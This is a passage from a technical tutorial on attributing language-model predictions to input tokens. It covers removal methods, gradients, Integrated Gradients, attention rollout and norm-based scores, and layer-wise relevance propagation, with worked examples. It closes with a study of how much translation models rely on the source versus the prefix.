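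to the running score of every replaced token and subtracts the same amount from all the others. If the probability drops by 0.4, replaced tokens gain 0.85 and the rest lose 0.85. A token that the prediction depends on will gain in most of the steps that replace it, so it rises gradually above tokens that merely happened to share those steps.

The process stops when the right token is still among the model's top three predictions after RoBERTa replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Zhao and Shan average three such runs. A softmax turns the running scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they represent shares of importance rather than of the output. The softmax removes the sign, so a token that counted against the prediction looks the same as one that had no effect.

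Across six models from the GPT and OPT families, a run took 108 to 364 steps on average with plausible words as replacements, and 3,126 to 4,878 with random words. The plausible words clearly saved time, but it is less clear that they improved the scores. On a measure of how far the model's predictions shift when high-scoring tokens lose part of their embeddings, random replacements did better for all six models. On the companion measure, which keeps the high-scoring tokens, they did better for four. Even with plausible words, the method takes a lot of computation, because each output token requires three runs of a hundred or more steps.

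### Gradient and gradient × input

To compute the gradient, we let $n$ and $b$ vary smoothly between 0 and 1. The derivative of $f$ is $-0.5 + 4b$ with respect to $n$ and $-2 + 4n$ with respect to $b$. With both words present, the gradient is (3.5, 2.0).

These numbers measure sensitivity, so their size depends on the units of the input. If we recorded the presence of "bad" as 10 instead of 1 and adjusted the formula to give the same outputs, the derivative for "bad" would shrink to a tenth of its size. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by its input's value, which cancels the change of units. Both inputs are 1 here, so the scores stay at 3.5 and 2.0.

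They equal the leave-one-out scores because $f$ changes at a constant rate when only one word varies. A transformer's output doesn't change at a constant rate, so the two methods give different scores for a real model. For a token with embedding $e$ and gradient $g$, the gradient score is the dot product $g \cdot e$. It estimates how far the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient kept its value at the real input throughout.

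With this assumption, the method needs very little computation, because one forward and one backward pass cover the whole prompt. The computation grows with the length of the output, since each generated token is a separate target. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that noise can also build up over the steps of a long generation.

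The assumption fails where the function has levelled off, which is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only input and has raised the output from 0 to 1. The same thing happens with "superb" and "wonderful". When both words are present, $u + v$ is 2, which is past the bend at 1, so each word's gradient is zero. Gradients and leave-one-out both miss redundant words because they measure only changes close to the full text.

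### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients looks at the whole way from the reference to the real input. It moves along the straight line between them, averages the gradient over that line, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has travelled. For input $x$ and reference $x'$, the score of entry $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

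In the "not bad" function, the reference has $n = b = 0$, and at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the input, both equal $\alpha$. The derivative for "not" is then $-0.5 + 4\alpha$, which averages 1.5. The derivative for "bad" is $-2 + 4\alpha$, which averages 0 because "bad" lowers the score over the first half of the line and raises it equally over the second. These averages match the Shapley values.

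The method also handles saturation, giving "superb" and "wonderful" 0.5 each. In the one-input example, as $x$ increases from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1.

Completeness holds for every differentiable function, and for functions with bends such as ReLU:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

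This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each small step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each derivative times the movement of its input, and an input's score is the total of its terms over all the steps. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 1.5 for "not" represents 1.5 units of the target, whereas the 3.5 from gradient × input does not represent a portion of any total.

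Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total. A path that first brings in "not" and then "bad" would give −0.5 and 2.0, which also add up to 1.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* cites a theorem that only methods based on paths from the reference to the input always meet four requirements: the scores depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it; an input that the function ignores scores zero; the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores; and completeness holds. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

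Averaging over several paths allows other methods, including Shapley values, which average over the $n!$ paths that switch on one input at a time. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the entire output of 1. Shapley values assign each input one half, since the output rises only when the second input is switched on. The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients calls a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

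A computer evaluates the gradient at a finite number of steps along the line, typically 20 to 300, with a forward and a backward pass at each. If it uses the gradient at the end of each of 20 equal steps, "not" gets 1.6 and "bad" gets 0.1, for a total of 1.7. With 300 steps the total is 1.513. Completeness is a useful check here, because the gap between the total and the true difference of 1.5 shows how much error the steps introduce. Using the gradient in the middle of each step would give exact results for this function, though not for a transformer.

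### Paths between words

Embeddings create a problem that the toy function doesn't have. The point halfway between the embeddings of the mask token and "bad" doesn't correspond to any word. The model wasn't trained on it, yet its gradient counts as much in the average as the gradient at "bad". The same is true of every other token, since all the embeddings move at once.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* replaces the straight line with a path through points that are real words or close to them, and reports better results than the original method on several models and datasets. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* chooses its points differently and claims further gains on almost all of its three measures for sentiment and question answering. The size of these gains is hard to judge, because the first variant's advantage reversed when Enguehard changed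 the reference from padding to the mask token.

Enguehard also objects that a path through real words can pass through sentences with a different meaning. His Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed, which resembles how BERT learned to fill in a single missing word. On the "not bad" function, the method moves "not" from 0 to 1 while "bad" stays present, giving "not" a score of 3.5. "Bad" scores 2.0.

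These are the leave-one-out scores, and the match is no accident. By the same theorem that guarantees completeness, the scores of all the entries in a word's embedding add up to

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

The word scores, before Enguehard rescales them, therefore equal the leave-one-out scores from masking each word once, apart from numerical error. Sequential Integrated Gradients needs a full set of steps for every word to compute them. Unlike leave-one-out, it shows how a score is spread over the entries of the embedding, but few readers want that. It also gives up completeness for the sentence as a whole, and redundant words can again score zero.

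### Explaining a model through an interface

Gradient methods need the model's weights, so they can't be used on models that companies offer only through an interface. Removal methods need only the model's outputs, and Madsen and colleagues accordingly list SHAP among the methods that only require running the model. The outputs needed vary by method. ReAGent needs the probability of a particular next token. ContextCite needs the probability of an entire answer that the user supplies along with an altered context, and an interface that returns only newly generated text doesn't provide it.

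In 2026, Shilpika and colleagues proposed a score that compares the probability of a response with and without knowledge of one prompt token. This score also works without access to the model's weights. They note that the probabilities it uses are easy to obtain when the model runs on one's own machine, as opposed to through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. But each candidate replacement alters the text that follows it, so calculating the score over the full vocabulary would take tens of thousands of evaluations for each prompt position.

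In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use only text. They collect many prompts and responses from a closed model and train a network to judge whether a prompt and a response belong together. The training contrasts real pairs with responses from people or other models, and parts of real pairs with mismatched parts. This network guides the training of an interpreter, which marks the prompt sentences behind a chosen sentence of the response. The interpreter learns to select prompt sentences that fit the chosen sentence well and leave out those that fit it badly. After training, it runs in a single pass without querying the closed model, although fresh queries during training can improve it.

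This means each explanation takes almost no compute, but it also changes the evidence behind the explanation. Leave-one-out alters the prompt in question and records what the model does. The interpreter infers from other conversations which sentences usually go with such a response, and its designers call the result observational rather than causal. If the model reacted to one prompt in an unusual way, the interpreter would be unlikely to detect it.

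An even cheaper method is to ask the closed model which parts of the prompt mattered. Rezaee and colleagues reject this as circular because the explanation comes from the same process the user wants to check.

### Access, cost, sign and completeness

In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens or sentences in the input, and $m$ is the number of steps along a path. The compute listed is for one target. A gradient call includes a forward and a backward pass.

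| Method | Access needed | Model calls | Keeps the sign | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | outputs | $n + 1$ | yes | no |
| Shapley values, exact | outputs | $2^n$ | yes | yes |
| Shapley values, sampled | outputs | about $n$ per order | yes | yes, even with few orders |
| LIME | outputs | one per random text | yes | not in general |
| Kernel SHAP | outputs | one per random text | yes | yes, if the fit matches both ends |
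| ContextCite | probability of a supplied answer | 32 to 256 | yes | no |
| ReAGent | next-token probabilities | three runs, each averaging 108 to 364 steps | no | no |
| Rezaee and colleagues' interpreter | text | none after training | no | no |
| Gradient | weights | 1 | yes, unless the user takes a norm | no |
| Gradient × input | weights | 1 | yes | only in special cases, such as linear functions with a zero reference |
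| Integrated Gradients | weights | 20 to 300 | yes | yes, up to numerical error |
| Discretized variants | weights | $m$ | yes | approximate |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | weights | $n \times m$ | yes | for each word's own change, not for the whole text |

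## Tracing a prediction back through the layers

Removal and gradient methods treat a transformer as a function from text to a number. Other methods use its internal structure and follow information through the layers to find out which tokens it came from.

### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights look like attributions because, at each position, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can attend to. The model computes these weights anyway, so a heat map of them needs no extra model runs.

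Two 2019 studies examined whether such heat maps explain predictions. Both used LSTM classifiers with a single attention layer. The LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, the attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank words roughly as gradients and leave-one-out do. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across film reviews, news, hospital notes, question answering and natural language inference, average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. When they replaced the LSTM encoder with a simpler one that processes each word separately, agreement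 with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that agreement was low because the LSTM mixes information between words. Its vector for "film" also carries information about neighbouring words, so a high weight on that vector needn't mean that the word "film" mattered.

They also expected different weights to produce different predictions. They tested this by shuffling the weights 100 times per text and, separately, by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time". The search found weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same output, and shuffling moved the output by a median of only 0.006. Hospital notes showing that a patient had diabetes were one exception. A few words were usually enough to identify the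 disease, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first result convincing but disputed the second. The alternative weights had been inserted by hand, one text at a time, and nobody had shown that a trained model would produce them. Many weightings give the same result, which is unsurprising because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens that all feed a single number. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

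They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. Making all attention weights equal lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. Shuffling weights on the news data is therefore weak evidence about whether attention explains predictions, because the classifier barely uses attention there.

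Next, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much from the originals as weights found separately for each text. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they gave both to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

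| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, so they contain information about which words matter for the task, but this result doesn't show why the LSTM made a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that models with very different weights can make nearly the same predictions, and say this should concern anyone who wants one faithful explanation from attention.

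Later work weakened the argument from low correlations. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five attribution methods on DistilBERT. Attention, combined across layers, agreed only weakly with all five (τ between 0.05 and 0.27), but LIME and Integrated Gradients agreed about as weakly with each other (0.11 to 0.29). Disagreement with other methods can't count against attention alone if those methods also disagree among themselves. Neely and colleagues suggest instead asking people whether explanations fit their intuition, but that would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

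### Combining attention across layers

A transformer has many attention layers, and by the upper ones each position already holds a mixture of tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace these mixtures back to the input. Rollout averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix of weights $W$, then adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the part of the residual stream that stays at its own position:

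$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the top layer down to the first gives the share of each input token at each final position.

For example, when a left-to-right model processes "not bad", the position of "not" can attend only to itself. If "bad" has attention weights of 0.6 on "not" and 0.4 on itself, adding the identity matrix and halving the result gives 0.3 and 0.7. In a second layer with the same weights, "bad" gets 0.3 directly from "not" and 0.7 from its own position, which is already 30% "not". The total for "not" is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$.

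After twelve such layers, the share of "not" would be about 99%. It grows at every layer because the first position never attends to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in models of this kind, and advise adjusting for how many positions each token can attend to. They developed the method on a small six-layer transformer without this restriction, trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In the final layer, the rank correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The gain was much smaller on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

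They also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest amount that could flow from each token to the output. It did about as well as rollout in the final layer and better in the middle ones, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length. *AtMan* (2023) therefore rules it out for large models.

Rollout does not use the target. Its scores for the final position are the same whether we ask why the model chose "good" or why it did not choose "poor", so it can't give contrastive explanations. It also assumes that an attention weight of 0.6 moves 60% of the information, whatever the value vectors contain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for how the model's hidden vectors change.

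### Measuring the vectors that attention moves

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector, and the vector may be long or short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the product. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out constant terms, position $j$ contributes $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to position $i$, and its score is

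$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j \rVert$$

A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.4, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8.

This explained a puzzle about BERT. Its heads often put very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, yet earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The heads seem to put their weight there when there is no useful information to collect. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. Frequency rank, which is higher for rarer words, had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight.

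Length ignores direction, so it can give credit to a vector that the others cancel out. Suppose a head adds (4, 1) from "not" and (−1, 1) from "bad", giving (3, 2). By length, "bad" supplies about a quarter of the total, although its first entry has the opposite sign to the output's. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduced ALTI, which scores each contribution by how close it is to the output. It adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries, subtracts this distance from the sum of the output's absolute entries, and replaces negative results with zero. The output's entries here sum to 5. "Not" is at distance 2 and scores 3, while "bad" is at distance 5 and scores 0. ALTI turns the scores into shares and multiplies them across layers, as rollout does.

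ALTI also calculates how much the residual stream carries forward, instead of fixing it at half. This matters because the real proportion varies. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of each attention block's output came from other positions and found that it was considerably less than half in the models it studied.

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) uses contributions of this sort to draw a graph for a single prediction. The method works backwards from the final position and keeps only the connections that contribute more than a chosen threshold. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied the method to multilingual models, points out that it needs no matched pair of prompts, unlike methods that swap activations between two runs. But it tends to find larger sets of components with more general functions.

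Methods that stop at the attention block leave out the MLP that follows, which can amplify or erase what attention brought in. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) addresses this with Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the whole layer's output changes at the other positions. But a large change in a vector may have no effect on the logit being explained, so finding a token's share of that logit requires starting from the logit and tracing backward.

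### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's value and divides it among the neurons of the last layer, then the layer below, and so on down to the embeddings. The amount assigned to a neuron is its relevance. "Neuron" here means any single entry of a layer's vector. If $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, LRP requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

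$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

This conservation rule is the layer-by-layer form of completeness when the reference output is zero. To satisfy it, each neuron $j$ divides its relevance into messages to the neurons that fed it, and each neuron $i$ adds up the messages it receives:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = v_{ij} R_j, \qquad \sum_i v_{ij} = 1, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

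A token's relevance is the sum of the relevance scores of its embedding's entries. Conservation does not determine the fractions $v_{ij}$, and different versions of LRP define them differently.

The basic choice is to divide relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If $x_i$ is the input and $w_{ij}$ its weight, the contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. The epsilon rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as the sum, to avoid division by zero:

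$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} \pm \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and its inputs contribute +3, +1 and −2, which add up to 2. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the messages are 1.5, 0.5 and −1. Their signs show which inputs raised the neuron's value and which lowered it, but the messages can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If the last contribution were −3.9, the sum would be 0.1 and the messages would be 30, 10 and −39. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would halve these messages, but they would then add up to 0.5, so half the relevance would be lost.

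The alpha-beta rule avoids this by treating positive and negative contributions separately. In the form that Voita and colleagues use,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

where $z^+$ keeps positive contributions and sets the rest to zero, and $z^-$ does the opposite. A third option, the gamma rule, increases positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ before dividing. The table applies all three to the same neuron, assuming for the gamma rule that its inputs are positive.

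| Rule | Input contributing +3 | Input contributing +1 | Input contributing −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic (epsilon near zero) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Every row adds up to 1, but the opposing input's share ranges from −1 to 0.5. In the last row, its share is positive and the largest. The negative part of the formula divides one negative number by another, which gives a positive result, so evidence against the neuron looks like evidence for it.

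Voita and colleagues chose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ after judging the patterns in heat maps from the equal setting unreasonable. The example shows why that might happen. With these values, relevance is never negative, so they can read it as a percentage of the prediction. A word that only counted against the prediction also gets zero, just like a word that played no part.

The remaining step in an ordinary layer is the non-linear function applied to each neuron. Since this function has one input and one output, LRP passes the relevance through unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers nevertheless left out the MLP blocks and used LRP only inside attention.

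LRP takes about as much computation as a gradient. In a linear network without constant terms, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input and as setting each input to zero in turn. For other networks, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a form that multiplies the input by a modified gradient and needs only one backward pass.

### Products, softmax and layer normalisation

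The basic rule assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Three operations in a transformer do not work this way.

Attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors. Both depend on the text, so neither is a fixed weight, and a further rule has to divide the credit between them. The "not bad" function, $f = -0.5n - 2b + 4nb$, also needs such a rule to divide the 4 between "not" and "bad". An equal split gives 1.5 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the same as the Shapley values. If we treat $n$ as a fixed weight and give all of the 4 to $b$, "not" gets −0.5 and "bad" gets 2.

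LRP researchers have tried both solutions. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits it equally. If $o_{ip}$ is entry $p$ of the mixed vector at position $i$, the two halves are, leaving out $\varepsilon$,

$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}} R(o_{ip}), \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}} R(o_{ip})$$

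CP-LRP assigns relevance to the content that attention heads moved, but not to words that only influenced the attention weights. AttnLRP includes those words, so it must also propagate relevance back through the softmax that produced the weights.

Softmax is the second difficult operation. Every output depends on every input, and inputs that are all zero still produce equal positive weights. Voita and colleagues approximate it with a Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a constant plus a linear part. They expand around zero but take the derivatives at the actual input, so input $i$ of $n$ contributes

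$$z_i = \frac{1}{n} f(0) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\, x_i$$

They then apply the alpha-beta rule to these contributions. AttnLRP also uses a linear approximation, but leaves the constant out. If $s_i$ is the attention weight that softmax computes from the score $x_i$, its rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_k R(s_k) \Big)$$

Softmax turns scores of 2 and 0 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, the two scores' contributions under Voita and colleagues' rule are 0.46 and 0.25. The rule divides the relevance in proportion, so the scores receive 0.65 and 0.35. This preserves the total, but the score of zero receives about a third of it because the constant is shared equally. Under AttnLRP's rule, the scores receive 0.24 and 0, and the remaining three quarters or so of the relevance stays with the constant and never reaches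 the input.

The third difficulty is layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's average and divides by its spread, so (3, 1) and (6, 2) both become (1, −1). Because doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, gradient × input sums to zero across the vector, and relevance propagated this way would vanish. One remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant, which makes the operation linear. Voita and colleagues use their Taylor rule for layer normalisation and residual connections, and the alpha-beta rule rescales the contributions to preserve the total.

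### Relevance that belongs to positions

A transformer also needs information about word order. Some models add a position vector to each embedding, and others, including the Llama models, apply a position-dependent rotation to the vectors that attention compares. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers gave this information no relevance. If an entry of the first layer's input is 4, with 1 from the word and 3 from its position, the basic rule assigns three quarters of the entry's relevance to the position. Scores for words alone omit that share, which breaks conservation.

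PA-LRP keeps the relevance assigned to position. When a model adds position vectors to its token embeddings, PA-LRP uses the basic rule. When a model encodes position through rotations, PA-LRP assigns relevance to the rotation at every layer, taking half of what AttnLRP assigns to each of the two vectors that attention compares. A token's final score is the positive relevance of its embedding plus the positive relevance of its position in all the layers.

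PA-LRP was compared with AttnLRP by adding or removing tokens in order of relevance and tracking the model's output. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, the main score when adding tokens was 0.365 for AttnLRP and 0.377 for PA-LRP. Positional relevance alone reached 0.374. The gain in next-token prediction was smaller, from 0.559 to 0.562.

Part of PA-LRP's improvement may come from how it adds up relevance. On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, PA-LRP scored 0.796 and AttnLRP scored 0.779. Without the separate positive sums for each layer, PA-LRP's score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's, although it still did better than AttnLRP on a second measure. Because PA-LRP discards negative values, its final scores no longer add up to the model's output, even though Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules for rotations conserve relevance.

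These special rules make LRP laborious to implement. According to *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), the software for AttnLRP needs a custom copy of each model it supports. Their system, DynamicLRP, defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, and these covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures. This removes most of the programming for a new model, but researchers still have to choose the rule for each operation. For the sum of $a$ and $b$, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance between the two terms in proportion to their absolute values. With $a = 3$ and $b = -2$, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the opposing term again gets positive credit.

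### Where LRP departs from leave-one-out

LRP and leave-one-out agree on linear networks, so LRP might serve as a fast substitute for leave-one-out on transformers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this and found two sources of disagreement.

Splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product can give different scores for the same function, depending on the order of multiplication. Let $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network computes $x_1 x_2$ first, that product gets half the relevance and $x_3$ gets the other half, so the inputs score 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_2 x_3$ first, they score 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in either order, because setting any input to zero makes the output zero.

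You et al. confirmed the effect with two small attention networks for recognising handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and no softmax, and differed only in the order in which they multiplied their matrices, so they computed the same function. AttnLRP's scores for the two should therefore have had a correlation of 1, but the correlation was 0.79. The scores' correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

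The other source is softmax. You et al. fine-tuned BERT on short review sentences from SST and on full IMDb reviews, and computed leave-one-out scores by blocking attention to one token at a time. The table shows each method's average correlation with these scores. It also shows how much higher the model's output stays when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first than when the highest-scoring tokens are. A larger gap means the method's scores separate important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly.

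| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDb | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP, which passes no relevance back through softmax, agreed with leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP did on SST, but barely more closely on IMDb. You et al. also blocked relevance from passing through softmax in only some layers, and found the largest gains in the middle and later ones.

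They suggest two reasons. First, when attention scores are large but similar, the weights look even and the derivatives reveal little, although removing a token could have a large effect. Second, when the scores are all equal, softmax still produces positive weights, so LRP may spread relevance over tokens that provided no evidence. The second reason fits Voita and colleagues' rule better than AttnLRP's, whose formula gives no relevance to a score of zero. The experiment also can't completely isolate the effect of softmax, because CP-LRP also drops the equal split between weights and values.

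A low correlation with leave-one-out doesn't necessarily mean LRP is wrong. The leave-one-out scores for "not bad" add up to more than the output, so no rule that conserves relevance could match them. On the IMDb reviews, both versions of LRP separated important from unimportant tokens about twice as well as leave-one-out did, possibly because long reviews repeat their verdict and leave-one-out undercounts redundant words.

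## Measuring source and prefix contributions in translation

A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the prefix, the part of the translation it has already generated. Too much reliance on the prefix is the usual explanation for hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source. To measure each contribution, Voita and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to translation models and added up the relevance separately for the source and the prefix.

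### Dividing a prediction between two texts

These models have two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole source sentence and produces a vector for each source token. The decoder generates the translation from left to right. Each decoder layer has one attention block that takes information from the prefix and another, called cross-attention, that takes information from the encoder's vectors.

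For each word of the translation, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the logit of the token that the model ranks highest.
2. Pass its relevance down through the decoder. At every layer, cross-attention diverts some of it to the encoder.
3. Pass the diverted relevance down through the encoder to the source embeddings.
4. Add up the relevance of all the source tokens, and separately of all the prefix tokens.

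If we scale the logit to 1, and $R_t(x_i)$ and $R_t(y_j)$ are the relevance of source token $i$ and prefix token $j$ when the model predicts word $t$, then

$$R_t(\text{source}) = \sum_i R_t(x_i), \qquad R_t(\text{prefix}) = \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j), \qquad R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

The first word has no prefix, so its source share is 1.

Voita and colleagues trained models with six encoder and six decoder layers on 1 million to 30 million English–French sentence pairs from the public WMT14 dataset. Most of their results come from the model trained on 1 million pairs. They averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs that all had the same lengths, typically 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens, so the results describe general patterns rather than any single translation.

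The source's share of the total contribution falls as the translation gets longer, and drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues suggest that a longer prefix makes it easier to determine which source tokens to use, but harder to keep the translation fluent.

They also used entropy to measure how widely the relevance spreads. Entropy is zero if one token has all the relevance, and highest if every token has the same amount. For source tokens, it rises over the first two thirds of the translation and then falls, but it is very high when the model generates the final punctuation mark and the end token. Ending a sentence seems to require information from all over the source.

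### Unrelated prefixes and exposure bias

Voita and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prefix by giving the model prefixes from unrelated French sentences. The source share dropped sharply at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long, and the remaining source relevance was spread widely. The source share was higher with the model's own translations as prefixes than with human translations, perhaps because the model's sentences are simpler.

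The comparison with unrelated prefixes is complicated because the explained logit belongs to the token the model ranks highest, which changes with the prefix. If an unrelated prefix stops in the middle of a set phrase, the most likely next word completes the phrase, and the source has little influence on it.

A translation model is ordinarily trained to predict each word of a human translation from the correct preceding words. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich argued that it makes models rely too much on the prefix, and showed that a different training method, minimum risk training, reduces hallucinations. They did not measure how much models rely on the prefix.

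Minimum risk training scores whole translations. The model produces candidates $\tilde y$ for a source sentence $x$, and training lowers the expected penalty

$$\sum_{\tilde y} P(\tilde y \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde y, y)$$

where $\Delta$ is larger the less a candidate resembles the human translation $y$. Voita and colleagues used 50 sampled candidates plus the human translation, after a period of ordinary training. They also tried word dropout, which replaces 10% of the tokens in the source or the prefix with random ones during training. The table compares each method with ordinary training.

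| Training method | Source share, model's own prefix | Source share, unrelated prefix | Source relevance, model's own prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | higher | highest of all | more concentrated |
| Word dropout in the prefix | higher | higher | more spread out |
| Word dropout in the source | about the same | lower | more spread out |

These results fit the idea that exposure bias increases reliance on the prefix, but the word dropout results have a simpler explanation. Random tokens make a text less reliable, so the model learns to depend on it less, whether or not exposure bias is involved. The minimum risk training results are better evidence, though that method also changes what the model is rewarded for.

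### More data and longer training

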